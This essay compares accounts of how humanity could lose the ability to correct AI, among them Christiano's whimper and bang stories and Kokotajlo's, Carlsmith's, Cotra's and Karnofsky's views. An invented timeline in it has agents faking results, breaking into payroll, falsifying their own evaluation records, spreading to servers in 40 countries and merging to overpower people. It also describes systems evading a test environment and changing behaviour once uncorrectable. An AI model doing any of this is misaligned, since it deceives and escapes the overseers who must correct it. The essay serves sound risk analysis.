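Yudkowsky doubted that Anthropic would get two extra years to test its ideas, or that it would succeed if it did. But he conceded that if a couple of years were enough, people might be able to gain that time through measures less drastic than a worldwide shutdown.

### Making the window longer

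Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. In it, he urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" to give safety measures time to catch up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and named METR as suitable. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of a slowdown, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump as opponents.

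Slowing down helps most if it starts early. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it takes about 14 months to grow from 16 hours to a working month. Halving the pace at the beginning extends this to about 27 months, enough time for a law that takes two years. Halving it after two doublings adds only five or six months, because most of the window has passed. A three-month pause adds three months whenever it happens, enough time for about one technical fix.

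A company that slows down alone can gain less time than these figures suggest. If its nearest rival is three months behind and doesn't slow down, the rival will catch up and set the pace for everyone. Amodei's proposal therefore depends on other companies following, and their public support is weaker evidence of that than a measured change in speed. METR's review, which covered the weeks before and after his essay, found Anthropic going about twice as fast as before.

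Secrecy makes coordination harder. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable safety argument, but withholding those details is also the kind of hoarding that Kokotajlo thought might give one company a decisive lead. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction is meant to protect safety or the company's lead.

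Kokotajlo's "AI 2040" plan would have the United States and China make their AI research extremely transparent to each other, so that neither feels it has to race, according to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with him. Such an agreement could add far more time for corrections than a pause at one company. It would also take time to negotiate, so governments would have to start well before they had proof that they needed it.

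Naam and Mowshowitz disagree about how fast AI is improving, but both want AI companies to disclose more. Naam would like the companies to compete to publish the best data on how AI performs in their own research, and Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, along with new safety and security measures. Disclosure wouldn't slow AI down, but if it let legislators learn about an acceleration six months sooner, they could start work on a law that much sooner.

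## How the gradual versions compare with the single-moment version

An extra six months helps only if people can still do something useful with the time. The versions of the no-retries premise differ on which ability people lose first, and this explains most of their other differences.

| Version | What people lose | How many AI systems | Moment or period | Could people recognise it at the time? | What counts as a retry before it | What would prevent it |
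|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-moment | Any chance to survive a mistake about one system | One | A moment, when somebody first runs the system | Perhaps not, since its makers may misjudge its power | Experiments on systems too weak to win | Aligning the system first, or never running it |
| Christiano's whimper | The ability to see what is going wrong and change it | Very many | Years | Many would sense it, but they might never agree | Better measures, while people can still design them | Assistants that reliably tell people the truth |
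| Christiano's bang | The ability to recover from many failures at once | Many | A threshold, probably crossed in a crisis | Hardly, because the systems still behave well | Failures that people contain one at a time | Less dependence on AI, or AI that doesn't seek influence |
| Kokotajlo | The influence needed to prevent a takeover | Any number | A day or several years | Usually only afterwards | Warning shots and campaigns while opposition is weak | Acting earlier, or agreements that move the date |
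| Carlsmith's six premises | Power that misaligned AI has gained in aggregate | One or many | Usually a period | Partly, as failures get worse | Every failure people correct, including very costly ones | Affordable alignment methods and shared rules |
| Cotra | Control of the AI's rewards | Many copies of one model | A threshold, perhaps months after deployment | Probably not, since good test results fit either case | Failed takeover attempts, if people do more than penalise them | Precautions aimed specifically at takeover |
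| Karnofsky | The ability to win a conflict with AI | Millions working together | A period | Partly, from thefts and other incidents | Shutdowns while companies still control the hardware | Rules for every company, and honest AI auditors |

No remedy works equally well in every version. Hospitals and power stations that can run without AI would help a great deal in the bang story but do little against a single system able to kill everyone.

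### Six invented years

In the fictional timeline below, every version applies to the same events. A company starts with 20,000 AI research agents, and the number grows tenfold each year. It always has 2,000 reviewers, who can each check the work of ten agents a day.

| Year | Agents | How often people check each one | What happens | Whose point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | Every day | An agent fakes a result. Staff find the cause and retrain the model within two months. | |
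| 2 | 200,000 | Every 10 days | Agents start deciding how other organisations should use AI. A bill to require human approval fails by three votes. | |
| 3 | 2 million | Every 100 days | Most pension funds now depend on AI shares, and the same bill doesn't get a hearing. Agents break into the payroll system, the company penalises this, and such incidents stop. | Kokotajlo |
| 4 | 20 million | About every 3 years | Agents design their successors and keep the records by which the company judges them. AI runs tax offices and police dispatching, and audits both. | Cotra; Christiano's whimper |
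| 5 | 200 million | About every 27 years | Agents rent servers in 40 countries. The last manual control rooms close. In December, a cyberattack hits the power grid. | Karnofsky; Christiano's bang |
| 6 | One merged system | People can't check it | The agents merge into a system that could overpower everyone by itself. | Single-moment version |

Kokotajlo's date is the earliest because he asks when people working to reduce the risk lose their influence. In year 3, no AI can take over anything, and any official can have an agent switched off. But the people who want restrictions can no longer get a hearing, though they came within three votes of winning the year before.

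In year 4, people lose their understanding of what the agents do. Christiano points out in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI may come to do this work too. After that, nobody needs to understand the tax office's software to install it. In the whimper story, this is when people can no longer design the checks themselves. Cotra's date also falls in year 4, because agents that can falsify their own records may now expect more reward from a takeover than from pleasing the company.

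Karnofsky's point of no return depends on how many AI agents there are and where their hardware is. The company could have switched off 20 million agents in its own buildings, but it can't reach 200 million spread across 40 countries. Christiano's "bang" comes slightly later, in December, when the grid fails and nobody can run it by hand. In the single-moment version, people are still safe from takeover at that point, because no single system could beat everyone else.

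Carlsmith's position is harder to classify. His six-step argument allows that people could recover even in year 5, after enormous damage. But in his later terms, people enter a global vulnerability condition in about year 4, when their safety starts to depend on what the agents choose to do or on whether restrictions hold. This begins a dangerous period that people may still get through.

Most of these dates are compatible, since people could lose political influence in year 3 and the ability to run a power grid in year 5. The main disagreement is about whether the early losses are permanent. If a government ordered every agent switched off in January of year 5, and the order worked but caused a deep recession, neither year 3 nor year 4 would have been a point of no return. Nobody in the story gives this order, so nobody learns whether the early losses could have been reversed.

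### What the versions have in common

In every version, things eventually go wrong faster than people can put them right. A commenter on *Irretrievability* describes this in terms of control theory, the engineering of keeping a system on course. The single-moment version resembles the failure of the Viking lander, whose controllers lost their only means of correction in an instant. Christiano's whimper is closer to the failure of Mars Observer, whose controllers could still send commands while the fault developed but had no sensor to show them that they needed to. In the whimper, people still have votes and laws but can't tell what to do with them.

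The versions also share a claim about incentives. Carlsmith gives the example of hiring a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. Hiring him needn't be a problem if he gets paid for his work, has no access to the company's bank account, and would probably get caught if he stole. If Bob became much better at hacking and hiding his tracks, stealing might become worth the risk, even though he would still want the same thing. Similarly, an AI system could behave differently once people can no longer correct it, without any change in its aims.

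Behaviour can depend on correction in this way even without planning. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from reproducing too quickly. Ofria's program tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. Ofria then randomised the environment to make it harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to speed up their reproduction only at random, so they sometimes passed the test and could reproduce faster afterwards.

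The incentives that change can be those of politicians or governments rather than AI systems. In Kokotajlo's second example, politicians stop supporting restrictions because AI makes so much money. In gradual disempowerment, governments have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer need. Both outcomes could happen without any AI system that behaves well only while somebody is watching, so detecting such systems wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

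### Institutions, practice and force

In the single-moment version, institutions matter mainly before the critical try, because they decide whether anyone runs the system and how carefully. In the gradual versions, institutions are part of what fails. A police force can lose its AI without losing control of the city only if it still has human dispatchers. Two countries with identical AI could therefore reach the point of no return years apart.

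One kind of failure can also lead to the other. A commenter on *What failure looks like* suggested that AI systems might merge, because they wouldn't have the coordination difficulties that limit human organisations. Some countries might forbid this, the commenter argued, but others would let a single AI run their whole economy to gain an advantage, and that AI could eventually overpower everyone. Year 6 of the timeline borrows this idea. Christiano replied that such mergers would make the risks he described worse without changing the broad outline. He thought it particularly important to describe failure under something like business as usual, so that people could separate objections to there being any risk from objections to factors that increase it, such as a fast takeoff.

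In the single-moment version, the value of early practice depends on whether lessons from weak systems still hold for one that could win. In the gradual versions, it also depends on whether people can still use those lessons. The staff who corrected the faked result in year 1 may know exactly how to look for another, but by year 4 they see each agent's work only once every three years.

The versions differ most over whether AI has to attempt a takeover. The single-moment version requires an attempt by one system, while Karnofsky's argument requires many systems to fight people together. He discusses their motives in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes, and argues that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires systems that seek power, but they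 needn't be trying to take over the world. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require systems to seek power.

Readers easily mistake Christiano's stories for peaceful ones. Another commenter on *What failure looks like* complained that its wording misleads people into thinking that no robot armies seize control in it, and cited a Vox article that described the whimper story as human irrelevance. The commenter argued that every effective army would be robotic by then, so AI systems in conflict with people would have military force that people couldn't overcome. If that is right, a gradual version can end in the same violence as the single-moment version. The AI systems wouldn't have to build or capture weapons, because governments would already have put them in charge of armies.

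### Is it really a last try?

Some critics object to the word "first". They say general AI systems already exist but are much too weak to disempower humanity, and that developers will align and correct a long series of them before any becomes dangerous. If "first critical try" just means the final system before people lose control, "last try" would be more accurate, and people would have had plenty of practice by then. Other AI would also have done much of the work of building that system, so it might hardly count as humanity's try.

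The critics are right that people in the invented timeline run hundreds of millions of agents before the merged system of year 6. But that system is the last try only if it fails, because people can build another if it turns out to be aligned.

In the gradual versions, the critical step differs from earlier ones in that nobody could undo a mistake. It is like the first shift a night guard works alone after a thousand with a colleague, when he could empty the safe without anyone stopping him. His record shows that he can do the job, but whether it also shows that the safe is secure depends on how much of his good conduct was due to the colleague.

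The objection is strongest if the chance of a successful takeover rises in small steps. If one system would have a 1% chance and the next a 2% chance, people will already have experience with a system very similar to the second. The objection is weaker if a small gain in ability lets AI escape correction, or if people dismantle their means of correction between one system and the next.

A long run of well-behaved systems can also be part of the problem. In the bang story, it leads people to rely on AI so heavily that they can't recover. And if AI builds the final system with little human involvement, humanity's last try came earlier, when people decided to trust the AI that built it. The objection refutes a crude version of the premise, in which the first general AI anyone runs decides everything, but none of the authors compared here relies on that version.

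### Isn't every extinction risk like this?

Another complaint is that the premise is true but trivial. A commenter on *Irretrievability* asked whether there is any extinction problem that people would have more than one chance to solve. The examples included a giant asteroid about to hit the Earth and global warming that continues until agriculture becomes impossible.

One reply distinguished a critical try from a time limit. Suppose an asteroid will arrive in ten years and a mission to deflect it takes three. People can send one mission, see the result, and still have time for two more. If they have only two years, they can't complete any. In both cases the limit is time, since a failed mission doesn't prevent another. A shield close to the Earth would be different, because however early people built it, they would find out whether it worked only when the asteroid arrived. Running a misaligned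 AI that could overpower everyone is like relying on the shield, since the AI would stop people from trying again.

The gradual versions largely describe a time limit. In the invented timeline, supporters of the approval bill can reintroduce it every year after losing the vote in year 2, but by year 3 they have much less chance of winning. Kokotajlo's point of no return is often a deadline of this kind. It becomes part of a no-retries problem because people who miss the deadline face AI systems whose failures they can't correct.

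Global warming doesn't fit either description neatly. Another reply was that it would be very unlikely to kill everyone, but that it is difficult to reverse and there is no backup of the planet to restore. In the whimper story, damage similarly accumulates while people keep trying to deal with it.

Finality also isn't enough to make a risk alarming, as Carlsmith's supervolcano example shows. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, he mentions the 1945 Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. The physicist Hans Bethe had calculated that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Carlsmith imagines a version of the test in which Bethe was less certain. Igniting the atmosphere would be just as final, but there would be much more reason to worry about it.

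A commenter on that essay suggested four features of a first critical try:

- People have the option of starting some new process.
- They are unlikely to stop it once it starts, even if it goes badly, because they can't or because they won't.
- If it goes badly, the odds of doom greatly increase.
- There is a significant chance that it will go badly.

An approaching asteroid lacks the first feature, because nobody chooses to launch it. The supervolcano experiment lacks the fourth. Building very powerful AI has the first, and the arguments in the comparison table are mostly reasons to think it also has the second and third. Whether it has the fourth depends on how hard alignment is, which the premise doesn't settle. The words "or because they won't" are especially important for the gradual versions, in which people often could stop but don't, because they are making too much money or fear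 falling behind.

The no-retries premise isn't unique to AI. Carlsmith's 2021 report compares misaligned AI to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory. A plane crash does limited, contained harm, whereas an escaped virus spreads and gets harder to contain. He writes that bridges don't have to withstand a nuclear attack, but a building that stores a virus with a significant chance of killing nearly everyone should. The premise therefore puts AI in a small group of technologies that people can't safely develop by waiting for accidents and fixing the causes.

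People can't easily undo the spread of electricity or the internet, so the premise would be much closer to trivial if it meant only that they can't undo the spread of AI. But they can still repair a faulty power line, whereas AI systems might resist repair. Christiano told Filan that people would eventually be unable to roll back the changes AI had made because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world wouldn't want them to. He put the word in quotation marks because he was describing a world where AI does most of the work.

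### Preparing one system, or staying able to correct many

If the single-moment version is right, developers should concentrate on the critical try. They should work out which system it is likely to be, study it for as long as they can, and refuse to run it until they have good reason to trust it. If the gradual versions are right, the work is more routine and continues for many years. Governments need the power to recall a faulty model, and hospitals need staff who can manage without one. Companies need enough reviewers to keep up with their agents, or trustworthy tools that can do the reviewing.

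Having several safeguards helps only if they don't all fail together, as with Anthropic's tests. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about *defence in depth*, the strategy of using several protections so that some can fail without disaster. If the auditors, the police and the power company all use versions of one model, a single fault could disable all three.

Staying in control for years may also mean getting through many critical tries. Another commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out that if the tries are independent and never stop, people can't expect to survive them all unless the risk falls faster than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the try. For example, with risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving nine tries is only 1/10, and it keeps falling towards zero as the tries continue. The chance of survival never falls below a half if the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and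 so on.

This is less discouraging if the risks start small. If successive tries carry risks of 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on, disaster is still certain eventually, but people would have about a 74% chance of surviving ten tries and a 47% chance of surviving a thousand. They could also stop once they had systems they were content with.

AI systems may have more room for failure than people do. When a reader asked whether an AI would also get only one takeover attempt, one respondent doubted that a failed attempt would lead people to permanently prevent later ones. The system that failed might get no second chance, but another could try the following year.

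Correcting the earlier systems and preparing the final one require the same people. If the company in the timeline moves its 2,000 reviewers to the merged system two years early, nobody checks the 20 million agents already at work. But those agents will probably write most of the tests for the merged system, and if they are misaligned, even thorough preparation may produce little more than convincing reports. Preparing the final system well therefore requires the ability to correct the earlier ones. Even with that ability, it would not be safe to run a system that could defeat everyone and that nobody knew how to align.

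In *What failure looks like*, Christiano writes that it is hard to see how unaided humans could withstand a correlated automation failure without a large, deliberate effort to depend less on potentially brittle machines, and that this effort might be very expensive. It would be least disruptive at the beginning. In year 2, a police force could turn off its dispatching software for one day a month and work by radio with few delays. By year 5, the same exercise would put lives at risk, and the police chief would have a good reason to cancel it.
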